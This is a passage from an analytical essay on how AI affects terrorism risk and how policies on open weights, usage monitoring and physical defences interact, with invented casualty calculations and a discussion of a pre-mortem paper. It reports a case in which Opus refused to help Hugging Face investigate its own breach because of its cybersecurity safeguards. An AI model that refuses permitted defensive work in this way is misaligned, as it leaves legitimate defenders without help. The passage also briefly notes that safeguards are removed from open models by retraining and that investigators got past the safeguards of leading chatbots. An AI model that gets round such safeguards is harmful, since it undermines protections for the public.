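Or the official could mean that AI has changed ordinary attacks very little but adds a small chance of something much worse. Several of the sceptics hold a view close to this. Broekaert and Clarke think that AI has mostly extended what Islamic State was already doing, yet they also call it a "novel yet dangerous tool" and worry about extreme cases. These views are consistent because a technology can make the worst attacks more likely without changing the typical one.

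Someone can also consistently hold the opposite combination, believing that AI helps terrorists a great deal but opposing keeping model weights secret. They may think that secrecy will fail, or that losing research and competition would do more harm than the attacks.

### Monitoring one model and publishing another

A company can monitor its hosted model and publish an equally capable one without contradicting itself, but it loses most of the benefit of monitoring. The users it bans have the most reason to download the published model. Tse and colleagues note that developers have limited means of tracing an open-weight model once different versions of it have spread, so the company can do little to monitor those users after they switch.

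Some of the benefit remains. An impulsive teenager may stop at the first refusal, and a careless plotter may reveal himself before he thinks of switching. Others may lack the hardware to run a large model.

How much monitoring still helps after a company publishes a model depends on how much stronger the monitored model is than the published one. A company that publishes a small model and monitors a far stronger one is being consistent, and several companies do something like this. Tse and colleagues suggest also measuring, before development begins, the gap between what a model will do with its safeguards intact and what it can do once they are removed. They cite evidence that this gap grows as models get larger. If so, developers who judge a model by its refusals will underestimate what they are releasing, and the error will be greater for larger models.

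The conflict is harder to resolve when different companies are involved. A company can monitor its own model perfectly and still lose most of the benefit because a competitor publishes an equivalent one. The company has not been inconsistent, but a government that relies on monitoring without limiting publication makes the same mistake as a company that monitors its model and also publishes it, as long as the published models are about as capable as the monitored ones.

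### Can AI help defenders but not attackers?

The same AI models can summarise documents, translate messages and find mistakes in a plan for both terrorists and the people trying to stop them. Anyone who expects AI to help one side a lot and the other hardly at all therefore has to explain the difference. That includes people who dismiss the idea that AI makes terrorists more capable but promise that it will transform counterterrorism.

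Byman and Subrahmanian can consistently hold, as they do in their CSIS brief, that AI will increase terrorists' abilities only modestly while it strengthens the tools used against them. Many attackers are short of materials, accomplices or nerve, and advice from AI doesn't supply any of these. Police and intelligence services often have more information than they can read, and AI is well suited to that problem. Defenders may also have private data, better computers and the legal power to act on what they find.

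None of these explanations fits every attack and every defence. More data helps an agency sort tips but doesn't help a hospital that has run out of masks. If terrorists lack nerve, AI could help them by encouraging them, even if its instructions don't help.

People who expect AI to help attackers more have to meet the same standard. Scharfman and Strahle meet it for biology by arguing that advice can improve much faster than factories and buildings.

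Safeguards can also reverse an advantage that defenders would otherwise have. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) reports that Hugging Face wanted to investigate its 2026 breach with Anthropic's Opus model, but Opus refused because of its cybersecurity safeguards, so the company used an open-weight model instead. Somebody who supports both strict filters and defensive AI therefore needs a way to let defenders through, ideally within minutes of an attack. Identity checks done in advance could provide it. Without them, strict filters push defenders towards open models, which the same person may want to keep from the public.

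This case concerned hacking, where a defender needs an answer quickly and asks questions that sound like an attacker's. A city planning barriers for a Christmas market has much less reason to worry about refusals.

### Accepting a risk you believe is catastrophic

Someone who believes that AI creates a 1 percent chance each year of an attack that kills a million people should expect an average of 10,000 deaths a year. A precaution that removed a tenth of the risk would save an average of 1,000 lives a year. This person can't call the remaining risk tolerable just because an attack is unlikely.

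There are only a few other reasons to accept the harm. Every further precaution might be so expensive that the money would save more lives elsewhere, the precautions might not work, or they might make some other danger worse, as when a restriction slows down vaccine research. Someone who believes the precautions won't work is closer to being resigned to the harm than to finding it tolerable, and still has good reasons to prepare for the attack.

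The online essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* weighs the costs and benefits of open models that could help people make CBRN weapons. Its conclusion depends heavily on the author's greater worry that future AI systems will take control from humans, which could kill most or all people. The essay also calls it "easily worthwhile" to reduce the danger from open models in various ways, and it aims partly to prevent badly targeted campaigning.

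A larger danger doesn't by itself make a smaller one acceptable, just as the risk of cancer isn't a reason to drive without a seat belt. The argument works if preventing terrorism would make a takeover more likely, for instance by making safety research harder, or if campaigners have so little time and influence that they must choose. Both are possible, but the second reason is much weaker for governments, which have far more staff than campaigners do.

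The size of the risk is also uncertain. Kempkey and colleagues, who studied how smaller wars could make catastrophic terrorism worse, warn that the effect could be lower than they assess "or significantly higher", particularly for biological attacks. Someone who accepts a risk based on a best guess should therefore say what new evidence would change the decision. Otherwise, they may keep accepting the risk long after their reasons for doing so no longer apply.

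### Different answers for different attacks

Many of these conflicts disappear when people consider each type of attack separately. Someone can consistently believe that AI adds almost nothing to a knife attack, something to a bombing and possibly a great deal to a biological attack. The same person could then accept the remaining risk of knife attacks, support monitoring to catch bombers, and want the weights of any model with dangerous biological capabilities kept private.

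Evidence about one kind of attack should not reassure or alarm people about another. An article in TIME argues that making explosives, chemical weapons or a germ that doesn't spread between people involves different technical steps from making a pandemic virus, so each needs its own safety tests. It warns of a system that "fixates on guarding against the next pandemic" and neglects everything else. The point about testing is right even if pandemics deserve most of the money, because a virology test can't show whether a model would help someone make sarin.

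Breaking Defense (2026) went further in an opinion piece, urging AI companies to give conventional threats similar importance to CBRN threats and to hire terrorism specialists. One of its reasons is political. A major attack linked to AI could lead to hasty rules on filters, surveillance and the distribution of models, which could hold back American AI companies to China's benefit. This reason holds even if AI didn't make the attack deadlier, because the public might react just as strongly if the attacker had learned nothing new from the chatbot. So someone who doubts that AI helps bombers but wants models to stay open still has a reason to support cheap precautions now. It is a weaker reason to spend equally on conventional and CBRN threats, since pandemics could kill far more people.

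Splitting the problem has limits, though. If a model is harmless for bombings but dangerous for biology, the developer can't release only the harmless part. Filtering the training data helps somewhat, and a hosted service can apply stricter rules to biology than to chemistry homework. But a developer deciding whether to release open weights has to base the decision on the model's most dangerous ability.

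Someone may oppose publishing this month's best model now but support publishing it next year, after hospitals and DNA suppliers have prepared. They may also support both monitoring and physical defences, since monitoring may stop most careless attackers but physical defences are still needed against skilled ones.

### Putting the positions into one calculation

An example with invented numbers shows how the policies affect each other. Terrorists in a country would kill 50 people a year without AI. Unrestricted help from AI would add 20, for a total of 70.

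Companies now monitor their hosted models and block 70 percent of the users who are planning attacks. If blocked users are as dangerous as the others and cannot get similar help elsewhere, AI adds only 30 percent of 20 deaths, or 6, for a total of 56.

But if every blocked user switches to a downloadable model that gives three quarters of the help, those users account for 14 × 0.75 = 10.5 deaths instead of 14. With the 6 deaths from users whom monitoring missed, AI adds 16.5 deaths instead of 20, and the total is 66.5.

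Finally, the country builds a defence that halves the success of every attack, with or without AI. The total falls to 33.25.

| Policy | Deaths a year without the defence | Deaths a year with it |
|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 70 | 35 |
| No downloadable model, but no monitoring either | 70 | 35 |
| Monitoring, with a downloadable model available | 66.5 | 33.25 |
| Monitoring, with no downloadable model | 56 | 28 |

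Monitoring alone saves 3.5 lives a year. Keeping model weights private saves none on its own, because a plotter who can freely use a hosted model has no need to download one. Together the two policies save 14 lives a year, so someone who believes strongly in one has a good reason to want the other.

The defence, by contrast, makes monitoring and private weights less useful. Once it is in place, the two together save 7 lives instead of 14, because the defence would have stopped half of those attacks anyway. A government that has already built good defences should therefore be willing to give up less for restrictions, and one that already has restrictions should be willing to give up less for defences.

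The example also shows why people who disagree about AI can agree about defences. If the sceptics are right and unrestricted AI adds 2 deaths a year instead of 20, monitoring with a downloadable model available saves about a third of a life a year, a tenth of what it saved before. The defence saves 26 lives instead of 35, about a quarter less. A politician who did not know which side was right could support the defence more confidently than the monitoring, if they cost the same.

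They probably wouldn't. No single defence halves the success of every attack, and anything that came close would be very expensive. Companies already have the staff and software for monitoring. Monitoring might also save more lives than the table shows. If it led police to plotters who had gained nothing from AI, and so prevented 5 of the original 50 deaths, it would save at least 8.5 lives a year even with a downloadable model available. But it would save fewer if the users it missed were the most capable, which seems likely.

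### Four combinations that make sense

Authors tend to hold several of these positions at once. Four combinations are coherent, and each has identifiable supporters, though no supporter fits a combination perfectly.

Byman and Subrahmanian are the clearest example of expecting modest change while wanting strong defences. They think that as AI becomes part of everyday software, extremists will exploit its capabilities "opportunistically", and they want better counterterrorism tools. They also support testing AI on chemical and biological agents, which fits their modest forecast because they treat catastrophic weapons separately. Kapoor and Narayanan reach a similar policy, but they stress the weakness and dangers of controls on AI more than the limits of terrorists.

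This combination depends on governments building the defences. It would also fail if AI began to remove the obstacles that stop most attackers from succeeding, such as the need for accomplices. Juelich would also question whether "modest" describes the effect that former Boko Haram members told her about, though their testimony can't measure its size.

**Private weights and strict monitoring.** Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism comes close to this view. He writes in *Guardrails Under Test* that people can probably remove the safeguards from any open-weight model, which makes release "potentially catastrophically irreversible". *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) illustrates the fear behind this view by imagining what a group like Aum Shinrikyo could do with step-by-step guidance on making and spreading a pathogen. It adds that some leading systems without biological safeguards had already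 outscored experts on virology tests.

Such scores support the argument less than they seem to, because beginners in the Active Site trial had leading models without those safeguards and few finished the work. A larger problem with the combination is that it works only if nearly every developer near the frontier cooperates. In the invented country, the benefit falls from 14 lives to 3.5 if one company publishes a model three quarters as helpful, and to zero if the published model is equally helpful. Supporters of the combination should therefore care at least as much about an agreement with Chinese developers as about the security of any American company.

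**Rapid progress, watchful companies and better-protected targets.** In a March 2026 article in War on the Rocks, the author thinks that Western governments should put technological advantage first and "not limit core AI advances". The author also wants companies to monitor for abuse, governments to write clear legal rules and prepare to protect likely targets, and firms that host open models to account for the risks "as best they can". The author does not consider terrorism AI's most profound risk.

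This position accepts some residual risk in return for faster progress. In the invented example, the country with open models, monitoring and defences has 33.25 deaths a year, compared with 28 if it had no open models. Supporters have to weigh those 5.25 extra deaths against whatever openness contributes to science, business and safety research. They can reasonably think the exchange worthwhile, but they shouldn't claim that monitoring prevents all the extra deaths. Developers can also advance AI quickly without publishing the weights of every advance, so wanting faster progress doesn't settle whether models should be open.

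**Safer open models and preparation for their spread.** In a November 2025 talk, Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who studies the safety of open models, called them "wonderful, terrible and inevitable". *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025), a summary of the talk, reports about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had explicitly altered to remove safeguards. Choosing training data carefully makes a model roughly ten times as resistant to such tampering, but protected models still lose their protection after at most a couple of hundred steps of hostile retraining.

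*The Singapore Consensus* similarly describes safer open models as an "area of mutual interest" between countries, because the models cross borders and no single developer can control them. It also acknowledges that keeping some models closed could hold back science or concentrate power. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that open models could soon cross the danger thresholds that hosted models have been approaching, while techniques for protecting open models are less well studied. Toner's adaptation buffer also fits this view, since it treats the spread of dangerous abilities as something to prepare for.

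The weak point in this combination is the word "inevitable". Even if open models will inevitably reach a given level of ability, they need not reach it this year, and no particular company has to publish one. A few extra months could help a lot to someone building defences, so the combination does not justify publishing a dangerous model on the grounds that someone else would have done it later.

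### What would a first major attack tell us?

Casper has since looked at how these policies might fail. In October 2026 he published the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* with Juelich and others. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a disaster has already happened and try to work out what caused it. The paper examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to an attack. It describes two hypothetical attacks and ends with nine falsifiable predictions about the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack that AI makes possible.

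Casper explained the thinking behind the paper in a Harvard Gazette interview, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026). The paper counts a terrorist incident as major if it kills or seriously injures over 50 people, or causes at least $1 billion in damage. The team took these figures from laws on frontier AI.

In the interview, Casper said he thinks people can already predict that a very large attack would do its harm through biology, chemistry or hacking, the dangers that companies and government institutes mainly test for. He thinks they can also predict that such an attack will probably involve either an open-weight model or a hosted model with poor safeguards.

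If the first major attack is biological, it will strengthen the case for keeping model weights private and monitoring use strictly, and for faster work on air filters and vaccines. It will weaken the claim that AI leaves the threat mostly unchanged, provided investigators can show that the attackers needed AI's help. A cyberattack would be much weaker evidence about the biological threat, because AI can carry out a cyberattack by itself.

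A bombing could also pass the paper's threshold for harm. The attacks in London and Madrid both killed more than 50 people, and terrorists use bombs far more often than germs. If a cell plans the next such attack with a chatbot, many people will call it the first major AI-enabled attack, although it would fall outside the three kinds the predictions cover. Such an attack would support those who want companies to take conventional threats more seriously. Juelich's own interviews also support this view, since the former fighters described only conventional uses.

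**The kind of model.** Casper's expectation about models bears more directly on the four combinations.

| The attackers got crucial help from | Combinations it would support | Combinations it would weaken |
|---|---|---|
| An open-weight model | Private weights and strict monitoring; safer open models and preparation | Rapid progress, watchful companies and harder targets |
| A hosted model with poor safeguards | Private weights and strict monitoring, if other companies' safeguards were much better | Any that leaves monitoring to each company's judgement |
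| A hosted model with strong safeguards | Modest change and strong defences, for its emphasis on defences | Private weights and strict monitoring |

An attack with an open-weight model would not settle the argument between people who want to stop the publication of model weights and people who think it can't be stopped. The first group would say the developer should have kept the weights private, while the second would say society should have prepared for such an attack. To choose between them, investigators would have to find out whether a law could have been enforced against the developer, and whether the attackers could soon have got the same help from another model.

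The prediction about models is also harder to test than it seems, because after a disaster almost any hosted model that helped the attackers will look poorly safeguarded. GAO's investigators got past the safeguards of all four leading chatbots in spring 2026, so a critic could already call any of them poorly safeguarded. The prediction would be much more informative if it defined "well safeguarded" in advance, for example as a minimum score on a public test. Then an attack that used a model above that score would count against the prediction.

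The definition of "AI-enabled" matters just as much. If an attack counts whenever the attackers asked a chatbot something, the first major case could come soon and prove very little, because most people will be using chatbots for most things. If it counts only when AI gave the attackers help they could not have got elsewhere, investigators may never be able to show that an attack qualifies.

One attack, even a clear case, should change people's views only modestly. Suppose one expert expects 70 percent of major AI-enabled attacks to involve open-weight models, and another expects 40 percent. If someone who considers them equally likely to be right learns that the first attack involved an open-weight model, their confidence in the first expert should rise from 50 percent to 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.4), or about 64 percent. That is a reason to lean towards the first expert, but hardly enough to abandon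 a policy that rested on other evidence.
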